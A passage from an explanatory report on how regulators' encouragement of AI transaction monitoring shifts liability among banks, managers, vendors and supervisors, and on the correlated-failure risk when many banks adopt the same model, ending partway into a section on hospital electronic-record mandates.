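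Banks therefore pay for missed laundering mainly through public penalties. In October 2026 the US Treasury imposed over $1.21 billion in penalties on Bank of America. The bank admitted that it had wilfully broken the law and had failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, according to *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026). The OCC had already found, in a 2024 order, that the bank systemically failed to set appropriate thresholds in its transaction monitoring. Shareholders ultimately bear such a fine, and none of it automatically goes to the people the criminals stole from.

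### The firm answers for the tool

Regulators in Nigeria, Hong Kong and Britain all hold the firm responsible. The Central Bank of Nigeria told firms that using a vendor's platform does not relieve them of regulatory responsibility or of the burden of proving that the system works, and it gives no weight to vendors' own claims of compliance. The Standard (2026) reported that HKMA's Raymond Chan told a financial forum in 2026 that the regulator would never accept a bank's excuse that a machine had caused a problem with its controls. He also urged banks to move fast. In November Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

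There are good reasons to hold the bank responsible. It chooses the vendor, sets the alert threshold, decides how many analysts to employ and can switch the system off. If it could blame the vendor, it would have less reason to test what it bought. But a small bank may have to answer for a model that the vendor won't let it inspect.

In a recent case, Community Federal Savings Bank in New York used an automated system to sort its monitoring alerts. According to the OCC's *Consent Order*, faults in the system's logic, data and method made it close alerts that needed further review, and it closed a very high percentage of the alerts it received. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings, in which the OCC does not say who built the system or whether it used AI.

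The order, which OCC (2026) announced in May, makes the bank and its board responsible for fixing the problems. They must appoint a compliance committee, submit a plan within 90 days and hire outside consultants, one of whom will look for suspicious activity the bank failed to report. American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program* notes that this search can include old transactions the system closed automatically, and that the order is the OCC's second action against the bank since 2020. Reviewing the closed alerts by hand may take months.

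Merrill Lynch had delegated most of its monitoring to its parent, Bank of America, whose software gave each group of alerts a risk score. Merrill investigated only groups that scored 20 or more. Its own analyses had shown since at least April 2020 that some lower-scoring groups would have led to reports, but the threshold stayed at 20 until December 2023. In June 2026 Merrill agreed to pay $7.5 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates brokers, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026). Merrill neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing. The software presumably applied the threshold as people had set it, and the failure was leaving it unchanged after the analyses had shown what it missed.

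Regulators can also pursue individuals. In Britain, a regulator can fine or ban a senior manager if it shows that the firm broke a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, paid £81,620 in 2023 after a failed computer migration locked customers out of their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its supplier properly. In the United States, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, a former senior risk executive at U.S. Bank, $450,000 in 2020. The bank had capped the number of alerts from its automated monitoring so that its limited staff could handle them.

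It is much less clear what steps are reasonable for a manager responsible for a learned model. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how well senior managers must understand the systems they oversee, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the FCA expects. A cautious manager would at least keep evidence that they asked for test results, acted on the bad ones and argued for enough analysts.

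### When the supervisor recommended the tool

Banks can fairly complain that an agency should not urge them to use a tool and then punish them for its foreseeable errors. Every model misses some launderers and flags some honest customers, and a supervisor that recommends AI knows this. The bank that missed the 60 mule accounts might have caught fewer criminals under its old rules, but missing these accounts under those rules would have been less conspicuous than missing them soon after an expensive change of system.

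The complaint is strongest when a bank has tested a model well and the model still misses something. It is much weaker for the failures at Community Federal and Merrill, because no supervisor recommended closing nearly every alert or keeping a threshold that the firm knew was too high. HKMA recommended a type of technology and left each bank to choose the product, data and threshold.

Under FinCEN's April 2026 proposal, American institutions that "responsibly experiment" with new technology would face no additional risk of significant supervisory or enforcement action "solely" because they used it. FinCEN also accepted that no institution can detect every illicit transaction, and that a programme can be effective without preventing every minor abuse.

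The word "solely" excludes most of the cases that worry banks. Regulators object to the reports a bank failed to file, the alerts it closed wrongly or the tests it skipped, and rarely to the software itself. The OCC criticised Community Federal for its thresholds, weak audits and poor knowledge of its customers as well as for its automated triage, so the assurance would hardly have helped the bank even if it had been in force.

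The legal weight of FinCEN's assurance is also uncertain. It appears in the explanation of the proposal rather than in the text of the rule, and the consultancy K2 Integrity points out that it is unclear how much such passages will count in supervision and enforcement. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) stresses that the proposal provides no safe harbour from criminal law. The proposal would not stop a customer from suing either.

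American regulators made a more specific promise in December 2018, in a joint statement on innovation in anti-money-laundering work. They said that an unsuccessful pilot should not in itself lead to criticism. If a bank tested AI and found suspicious activity that its existing system had missed, they would not automatically assume that the existing system was deficient. This addresses a deterrent to testing, because the better a new model performs, the more evidence it may produce of the bank's past failures. But a pilot normally runs beside the old controls, and the regulators said much less about what happens after a bank switches them off.

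A more useful assurance would give a bank some protection, for a fixed period, against the ordinary errors of a new tool if the bank had tested the model, kept its old rules running, told the supervisor promptly about faults and repaired them. The supervisor could still act against a bank that ignored bad results, so Merrill, with three years of warnings on file, would not be protected.

### When official advice protects a firm in court

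Courts sometimes protect people who relied on official advice, but they generally want the advice to be clear, authoritative and directly about the conduct in question. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the government prosecuted a company for discharging waste into a river. The Supreme Court held that the company should have been allowed to show that official regulations had misled it into thinking the discharge was lawful.

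Informal advice provides much weaker protection. In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a health-care provider asked the insurer that handled its government payments whether it could keep certain money, and the insurer wrongly said yes. The Supreme Court let the government recover the money, partly because the provider had relied on spoken advice without getting a written ruling. A bank whose examiner praised its AI in a meeting would be in a similar position.

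Congress can provide firmer protection. Under a 2020 law, if a law enforcement agency asks a bank in writing to keep a suspicious customer's account open, the bank is not liable for doing so within the terms of the request, and regulators may not penalise it solely for complying. The request names the account and the period. HKMA's 2024 circular was far less specific, so it would be a poor defence for using a particular model and threshold.

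Following a regulator's advice may protect a firm from that regulator but not from anyone else. The FCA says it won't take action against a firm for conduct in line with its guidance, but that guidance doesn't bind the courts or remove a customer's rights. American courts usually treat compliance with a regulation as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that a firm took reasonable care. If the student sues over the way her bank treated her, the HKMA's encouragement of AI may help explain why the bank bought the model, but not why it never read her reply.

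### How encouragement can become a duty

A bank that declines to use AI may have the opposite problem. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had received weather warnings by radio and taken shelter, but neither of these two had a working receiver. Their owner argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios.

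In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable because its tugs lacked working radios. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Common practice is often good evidence of reasonable care, but courts decide what care is required, even when an industry has failed to act. Hand noted that a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. Some tugs already carried one, so the industry had not rejected radio altogether.

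Hand later gave a rough test for carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss, leaving out the precaution is careless when:

B < P × L

The fair way to judge a precaution that only makes harm less likely is to compare its cost with the reduction in expected loss. Suppose a bank with fixed rules has a 10% chance each year of missing a network that does HK$300 million of harm, and a model would reduce that chance to 6%. The model would reduce the expected loss by HK$12 million a year. If it costs HK$9 million, including the harm to customers it wrongly flags, the bank should adopt it. But if the model reduces the chance only to 8%, the expected loss falls by only HK$6 million, and keeping the old rules is reasonable.

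A supervisor's encouragement affects this calculation because it helps a claimant prove that the technology was available and that the bank knew about it. HKMA has told Hong Kong's banks in writing that AI-based monitoring is more effective, and it expects most of the banks it surveyed to use it soon. A bank without AI could find it hard to argue that the risk of relying on old rules was unforeseeable. Non-binding advice could gradually become close to a legal duty in this way.

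The comparison with radio has limits. A tug with a receiver would clearly have heard the forecast, but a claimant against a bank would have to show that a reasonable model would have caught the particular network, and banks have poor estimates of recall even for the models they already own. Hand could also start from the tug's duty to look after its tow, while courts seldom find that a bank owes a comparable duty to strangers robbed by its customers. *The T.J. Hooper* may influence shareholder claims, but otherwise its reasoning is more likely to matter when a regulator decides whether a bank's programme was reasonable than when a victim sues.

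Regulators already punish some firms for lagging. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services, a broker, $125 million. According to the law firm Miller Chevalier, the firm had promised in 2018 to improve its monitoring of foreign currency transfers but made no changes until 2021, and for years the monitoring was manual and error-prone. Troutman Pepper Locke reports that more than 50,000 transfers worth over $10 billion went unmonitored. FinCEN was punishing a repeat offender for a broken promise, so the fine doesn't establish that every firm must automate, let alone use AI. But a board that reads the UBS and Community Federal cases together may reasonably conclude that both delay and careless automation are dangerous.

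### What the customer can learn and contest

The student is in a worse position than the bank because banks must keep suspicious activity reports secret, so she may not know what hers suspects her of. American regulators explained in FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (September 2026) that this secrecy does not cover the underlying facts. A bank may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of transactions, ask where money came from, and say that it is closing an account because of suspected fraud.

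Morrison Foerster reads the statement as a sign that regulators want banks to be more open with customers. But the statement only permits explanations, so a bank that fears accidentally revealing a report will still find it safer to say nothing. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) notes that American prosecutors have reportedly begun to ask banks why they closed certain accounts. Those inquiries concern alleged "debanking", the closure of accounts for improper reasons such as the customer's politics, so they give little help to someone whom a model has mistaken for a money mule.

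Suing a bank over a suspicious transaction report is difficult because legislators want banks to report without fear of being sued. Hong Kong law protects a bank from damages for losses caused by the report or by what the bank does with the property as a result. American law also gives banks broad immunity, though federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether a bank must have acted in good faith to receive it.

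*Shah v HSBC* (2012) shows how hard such a claim can be to win. Jayesh Shah and his wife claimed more than $300 million after HSBC delayed payments in 2006 and 2007 while it reported its suspicions to the authorities. An appeal court ruled that the bank might have to prove at trial that it had actually been suspicious. The bank proved this, and the couple lost. English law requires little to establish suspicion, so a plausible model score and an analyst's note might be enough even if the customer was innocent.

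Closing an account is a separate decision from reporting a customer, and customers sometimes have more protection against closure. A provider must give at least 90 days' notice and a specific explanation to end many British payment contracts made since 28 April 2026. But the rules have exceptions for suspected serious crime, so they give the least protection to customers whom a monitoring model has flagged. Customers can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service without going to court.

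The EU AI Act adds less than its reputation suggests. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The exception applies only to the credit category, so other parts of the Act can still cover fraud detection. A system that only monitors for money laundering does not need the exception, because it does not evaluate creditworthiness.

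The exception dates from the original 2024 Act, and the 2026 amendments appear to have left its wording unchanged. Article 86 of the Act gives a right to an explanation only for decisions based on listed high-risk systems, so a customer flagged by a system covered by the exception normally cannot use that right.

European data-protection law fills part of the gap. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could cover a money-laundering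 score if the bank's analysts almost always accept it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an automated credit assessment had prevented a woman from getting a €10-a-month phone contract. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the company had used her data. A complicated formula would not have been enough. A bank could still withhold details that would reveal a suspicious activity report, since the GDPR allows governments to restrict access to prevent and investigate crime.

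European customers also keep the right to have inaccurate data corrected, complain to a data protection authority and claim compensation for harm caused by a breach. If a bank flagged a woman because its files still listed her as an unemployed student after she had started a well-paid job, correcting the file might help her more than an explanation of the model. The student in Hong Kong can also ask to see and correct her data, subject to exemptions for preventing crime, but the city's privacy law has no equivalent of Article 22.

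### The nearest person takes the blame

Inside the bank, the analyst is often the most visible person when a system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares a human operator in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it.

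One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the design of the controls had misled them. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Elish argues that automation had changed what pilots did and practised, but people still judged them as if they had been fully in command.

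The analyst who cleared the mule accounts could easily become a crumple zone. The case file contains the analyst's name and a written reason for each closed alert. It probably does not record the budget meeting where executives halved the time for each review, the vendor's choice of training data or the supervisor's speech about standing still, so an investigator who starts with the file will find the analyst first.

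After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She had reportedly been watching a video, so she bore some of the blame, but federal accident investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and its inadequate supervision of its drivers.

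Elish's examples show how the problem arises but not how common it is, because they are a few cases chosen to illustrate the idea. Published AML cases provide some evidence against it. The authorities usually penalise the institution, and when they pursue individuals they often choose senior ones, such as LaFontaine. Changpeng Zhao, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, received a four-month prison sentence, according to ABC News' *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (2026). But banks do not normally publish what happens to their analysts, so dismissals and ruined references would not appear in these cases.

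Requiring a human in the process may mainly ensure that there is someone to blame unless the bank records who set the threshold, who approved the time allowed for each alert and what the analyst could see when deciding. These records can make unfair blame less likely, and they also help show whether a senior manager was careful.

### Who judges the supervisor

The supervisor that recommended the technology is the hardest to sue. British law protects the FCA from damages unless it acted in bad faith or breached someone's human rights. An independent commissioner can investigate complaints against it and recommend a payment but cannot order one.

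In the United States, the government is immune from claims over officials' policy judgements. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court held that this immunity can cover even day-to-day management decisions if they involve judgement based on public policy. Federal regulators had informally advised a struggling savings institution on its management and daily business, and its largest shareholder blamed them for his losses and sought $100 million. A claim based on general encouragement to adopt AI would be even less likely to succeed.

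There is a sensible reason to give supervisors immunity. If they had to pay for every failure, they might avoid giving any advice, and taxpayers could end up compensating the owners of badly run banks. But immunity also means that a bank that follows a bad recommendation may have to pay for both the system and its failure, while the supervisor pays nothing.

Legislators provide some accountability. In January 2026, the Treasury Committee accused British regulators of taking a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed the public to serious harm. The law firm HFW points out that the committee has no power to impose legal obligations, but it published formal responses in April, according to UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025). In July, the FCA published a review of AI in retail finance, which Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) linked to the MPs' criticism.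 In Washington, by contrast, two senior Republicans pressed FinCEN to support AI more strongly. Legislators can make a regulator act, but they may care more about whether it is bold or cautious than about whether its advice was correct.

Auditors are better placed to check that. GAO's work on suspicious activity reports led to better statistics, and an audit office could examine a supervisor's advice to use AI in the same way. It would need the evidence the supervisor relied on when it called AI more effective, including evidence from projects that failed. It would also need the supervisor's correspondence with banks that doubted the advice, and the supervisor's reasons for each penalty it reduced because a bank used AI.

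The most useful record would show how well banks detect money mules. When police tell a bank that one of its accounts belongs to a mule, the bank can check whether it had already flagged the account. Suppose banks using AI had flagged 450 of 1,000 such accounts, and banks using fixed rules had flagged 300 of 1,000. That would support the supervisor's advice, though not conclusively, because the banks using AI might also be larger and better staffed. Comparing each bank with its own earlier results would remove some of that bias. The supervisor could publish totals without showing criminals how any particular bank detects mules.

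An auditor should also check whether banks are wrongly closing honest customers' accounts. It could draw a random sample of accounts closed after an AI alert, have independent investigators review the files in confidence, and publish the share of closures the investigators considered unjustified. The student would still not learn whether her bank had reported her, but someone outside the bank might find the mistake.

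## Many firms adopting similar tools at once

If one bank buys a poor model for detecting money laundering, other banks may still catch the launderers it misses. That protection weakens if a supervisor urges every bank to adopt AI and the banks all buy similar models. A bank with a deadline and few data scientists will probably buy from one of a few established vendors. Those vendors may rent computing power from the same cloud provider or adapt the same base model, a large general-purpose model that an AI company has already trained. This could lead to correlated failure, in which many firms' systems go wrong in the same way at the same time.

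### Three banks and two kinds of criminal

The HK$240,000 moved from the student's account to two other banks within an hour, so three banks had a chance to notice it. Suppose each bank catches 60% of laundering schemes. If their systems make unrelated mistakes, all three miss only 6.4% of schemes (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the systems are identical, all three miss the same 40%.

Other criminals need only one bank to miss them. A gang that wants to open mule accounts can try all three banks and use whichever one doesn't catch it. If the banks make unrelated mistakes, all three catch the gang about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so it gets past at least one bank 78% of the time. If the systems are identical, it gets through 40% of the time. Identical systems are therefore better at stopping a gang that can try several banks, but worse at stopping dirty money that has to pass through several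 banks.

| Systems at the three banks | Money that must pass all three gets through | A gang that needs one weak bank finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, each catching 60% | 6.4% | 78% |
| Identical, each catching 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Unrelated older rules, each catching 30% | 34% | 97% |

The last row uses the recall of the fixed rules in the million-customer example. If three banks with such rules all switch to the same model, each doubles its recall. But the share of money that gets through all three rises from 34% to 40%, an increase that none of the banks could discover from its own results.

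Real systems fall between these extremes. Banks' old rules were always related to some degree, because compliance teams read the same official guidance. A criminal who stays below a common reporting threshold can beat a rule based on it at every bank. Identical software can also give different answers, since the second bank sees only the money arriving from the student and not the eleven strangers who paid her. If three systems gave the same answer on half of all schemes and unrelated answers on the rest, the figures would be about 23% and 59%. These numbers assume that criminals do not learn, but a gang that finds a way to beat a shared model can repeat it at every bank that uses the model.

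Honest customers can also suffer when firms use the same model. The model in the earlier example wrongly flags 0.8% of them. Three unrelated systems with that error rate would all flag the same honest person about once in two million cases, while three identical ones would do so once in 125. Any system might flag a student collecting money for a group trip, so her real chance of being flagged by all three lies in between, but a shared model makes it harder for her to open an account elsewhere.

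### When a better tool makes the group worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a group can make worse decisions after all its members adopt a more accurate algorithm, even if nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm used its own evaluator instead, it would have a separate ranking that might correct a mistake in the algorithm's.

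The proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either ranking must be better, on average, than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, however good the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would prefer to use whatever the other does. Yet the two firms together would hire better people if both kept their evaluators.

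If an algorithm is exactly as accurate as the human evaluators, a firm whose rival uses it would rather keep its own evaluator, because an independent opinion has value. When the algorithm is just accurate enough to make that firm indifferent, the extra accuracy only makes up for the lost independence, while each firm faces a rival that has become better at taking the best candidates. Both are then worse off than they were with human evaluators. A slightly better algorithm gives each firm a reason to switch but still leaves the two worse off in total. The harm disappears if the algorithm becomes good enough, since a nearly perfect one would lead the firms to the best two candidates.

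Banks do not compete for launderers in this way, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. But a second independent opinion is valuable in banking too, and a bank choosing a model has little reason to consider how its independence benefits other banks. It is not yet known how much harm monoculture does in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) put an upper limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It left several other models for future work.

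### How concentrated the suppliers are

The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed UK financial firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The three most common providers in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. The model figure was 18% in 2022, according to the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Outside suppliers implemented a third of all AI uses, up from 17%.

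These percentages count how often firms named a provider, which may differ a lot from how much work the provider does. Firms rated only about 16% of the AI uses that third parties had implemented as highly material. The figures are also old for a fast-moving market. The next survey closed on 31 July 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), but its results had apparently not appeared by early December.

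The FSB found that concentration is greater in generative AI than in other machine learning. Building their own model would often cost financial firms too much, so they must either use a ready-made one or go without generative AI. In Switzerland, many smaller institutions rely entirely on outside providers for AI. When a supervisor encourages adoption, these firms are the most likely to respond by buying whatever is on the market.

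None of this proves that banks' monitoring models miss the same launderers. Two banks on the same cloud may lose their alerts in the same outage but still miss different launderers. If they use the same language model to summarise cases, it may leave the same kind of fact out of both banks' files. The three-bank example fits best where a vendor sells one ready-trained scoring model to many banks. Models that each bank trains on its own cases, as HSBC and OCBC did, probably differ more. A bank can reduce its dependence on a supplier by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers, but it will still share the model's errors with any other bank that uses it.

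Supervisors seem to know little about how easily banks could change suppliers. The FSB surveyed financial authorities in 19 jurisdictions and found little evidence that they were examining this in depth. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a workshop where participants considered how shared technical dependencies could create common points of failure. The danger extends beyond crime detection. The Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that a common weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misprice credit.

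### Powers over critical suppliers

British ministers have begun designating critical third parties, suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. In January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee told the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*. The first four designations, of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July. On 17 November the government added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Some of the nine develop AI models, but none is a stand-alone AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

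Designated suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The regulators can make rules for these suppliers, collect information from them and investigate them. But adding a supplier is slow. HM Treasury (2024) expected a decision to take about six months after the regulators' recommendation.

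The regime covers only the resilience of services to British financial firms. A vendor could comply fully if its monitoring model never went offline but missed the same 40% of schemes at every bank. The banks would still have to manage that risk, although none of them can see what the others miss. A supervisor could measure the overlap by giving several banks the same confirmed cases and counting how often their systems miss the same ones. Two systems that each miss 40% of cases should both miss the same case 16% of the time if their errors are unrelated, and 40% of the time if their errors are identical.

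The EU designated 19 critical technology firms in November 2025, and British and European regulators have since agreed to cooperate on oversight (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, 2026). The list includes some suppliers' EU subsidiaries, but regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited (Clancy and Pielichata, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, 2026). In September 2026, American regulators proposed closer oversight of core providers, which run banks' basic account systems, and said these firms sometimes tell banks too little (Campbell, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, 2026).

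### The Mythos meeting

In April 2026 American officials reportedly encouraged large banks to try Mythos, a model Anthropic had just announced. Anthropic said Mythos could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of companies, so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell then called the heads of large banks to a meeting at the Treasury.

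Officials have confirmed the meeting and its subject. White House adviser Kevin Hassett told Fox News that Bessent and Powell discussed the cyber risks with the bankers "to make sure that they were aware of them", according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). In a speech later that month, the Federal Reserve's Bowman said Bessent and Powell had convened the largest banks to discuss Mythos and what it meant for cybersecurity.

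Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that officials had arranged the meeting at short notice and that those summoned included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs (*Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that officials urged the banks to test Mythos on their own systems, according to Outlook Business' *US Authorities Urge Wall Street Banks to Test Anthropic Mythos AI*. This is the most important claim here, but it is also unconfirmed, and neither Hassett's quoted remarks nor Bowman's speech mentioned it.

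If Bloomberg's account is right, the officials went further than HKMA by suggesting a particular supplier. They apparently did not order anything, but a bank would find it hard to ignore a suggestion from the head of an agency that supervises it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was fighting that designation in court.

Banks that tested Mythos would probably not become as alike as banks that all replaced their monitoring rules with one model, because a scan for flaws adds to a bank's existing defences. But if banks dropped their other tests, they might all repair the flaws Mythos could find and miss the same others, which an attacker with a different tool could exploit.

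Access was a more immediate worry. Bowman said banks of all sizes had expressed concern about it, and JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic had publicly named as an initial partner. A small bank without access would still benefit if someone else found a flaw in widely used software and the maker released a fix. But it would get no such help with flaws in software that only it used or that its core provider had not tested.

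### Hong Kong and Europe respond

HKMA was more neutral about banks' use of AI in cyber defence than it had been in money laundering, and did not ask them to adopt it. HKMA's *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026), a circular sent on 2 June, told banks to review their defences on the assumption that attacks would become faster and more frequent, check their plans for recovering from a breach, and assess outside suppliers, which HKMA described as common "nodes" that attackers increasingly target. HKMA also announced a task force to share information about new threats, which could help banks without access to the latest models. It planned a first trial of a new framework for testing recovery in late 2026.

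The European Central Bank (ECB) pressed harder in a letter to the chief executives of the largest euro-area banks, asking them for an action plan by 31 October (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). The European units of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley also received the demand (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). On 7 July, the same day as the letter, the EU's body for monitoring systemic risk published a warning about cyber attacks using advanced AI. It had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June, according to Euronews (2026, *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats*).

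The ECB's letter did put some pressure on banks to adopt AI, because its short-term priorities included better "AI-enabled defensive capabilities". But the ECB suggested AI tools for finding flaws only "where appropriate", and only after a bank had assessed their risks and arranged safeguards and human oversight. It also postponed a yearly questionnaire by five months so that banks could concentrate on the work, a kind of relief that few deadlines for adopting AI include.

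The ECB intends to compare the banks' plans and share its conclusions with them. This comparison could show how many banks depend on the same supplier, which no bank can see alone. It could also make the banks' defences more alike if they all copy the plans the ECB appears to prefer.

### Are the laggards the weak points?

Officials who call non-adoption a risk can reply that criminals will gather at whichever bank has the weakest controls. Suppose two of the three banks already use the same model, which catches 60% of schemes, while the third still has rules that catch 30% and make unrelated mistakes. The third bank has four options:

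| What the third bank does | Money that must pass all three gets through | A gang that needs one weak bank finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old rules | 28% | 82% |
| Replaces them with the shared model | 40% | 40% |
| Buys a different model that also catches 60% | 16% | 64% |
| Adds the shared model and keeps its rules | 28% | 40% |

The officials are clearly right about the gang looking for mule accounts. The third bank is a weak point, and adopting the shared model halves the gang's chance of finding a gap. But when money has to pass through all three banks, the old rules are useful because they catch some of what the shared model misses. Keeping both systems gives the third bank both benefits, but it also produces more alerts, which a bank that adopted AI to save analysts' time may not want to review.

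The reply also assumes that the laggard's rules are worse and that the new tool would work there. Across the British economy, larger firms have adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. Many laggards are therefore probably small banks with few confirmed cases for tuning a bought model. If the model catches only 25% of schemes at such a bank, buying it will have made the bank a weaker point than before.

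## What earlier technology mandates did to safety

It is too early to know what pressure to adopt AI will do to safety in the long run. HKMA asked banks for their plans only in 2024, Nigeria's first deadline for automated monitoring falls in September 2027, and FinCEN's credit for using AI is still a proposal. But governments have pushed hospitals, airlines and carmakers to adopt safety technology before, and researchers and accident investigators have examined some of the results. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, partly because they record every death.

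### Paying hospitals to give up paper

In February 2009 the US Congress passed the HITECH Act, a law on health information technology, as part of its economic stimulus package. According to *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program*, the Act authorised tens of billions of dollars in subsidies for hospitals and doctors that adopted certified electronic health records. To get the money, they also had to use the records in specified ways, under a programme called Meaningful Use. The first stage set basic standards for recording and reporting clinical information, and two later stages had stricter requirements. From 2015, hospitals and doctors that did not take part received lower payments from government health insurance. Hospitals could still lawfully keep paper records, so the Act put strong pressure on them to adopt electronic ones but was not strictly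 a mandate.

The share of non-federal hospitals with electronic records rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 83.8% in 2015, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. Some hospitals would have bought the systems anyway, but such a large rise is hard to explain without the federal incentive payments.

The best-known safety studies concern one part of these systems, computerised physician order entry, which doctors use to prescribe drugs and order tests. Several examined software that hospitals had installed before the Act, so they can show the effects of order entry but not of the Act.

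*Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, 2005) identifies 22 ways in which drug-ordering software at a 750-bed teaching hospital made medication errors more likely. Between 2002 and 2004, the researchers interviewed and observed staff, ran focus groups and surveyed 261 junior doctors. If a drug's usual dose was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy stocked 10 mg units, the screen displayed 10 mg, and some doctors took that for the normal dose. Seeing all of one patient's drugs could take 20 screens. Reminders to renew antibiotics were stickers on paper charts, which doctors no longer looked at when they ordered drugs. Of the doctors surveyed, 83% had seen a patient's antibiotics lapse by mistake in the previous three months.

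Koppel and colleagues counted risks that staff reported, not injuries, and made no comparison with paper orders, which also cause errors. The survey covered only 10 of the 22 risks. The abstract gives the impression that three-quarters of the doctors had seen each problem, but the detailed answers vary more. For example, about half had cancelled a drug hours late because of the fragmented display, and 22% said this happened at least a few times a week. Critics quoted by American Medical News (2005) objected that the software dated from the late 1960s and that the hospital no longer used it.

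The study provides little evidence about the dangers of a rushed launch, because the hospital had been using the system since 1997. But it shows that serious faults can remain for years in software that staff use every day, so a longer deadline would not have been enough to remove them.

### The same supplier, with opposite results

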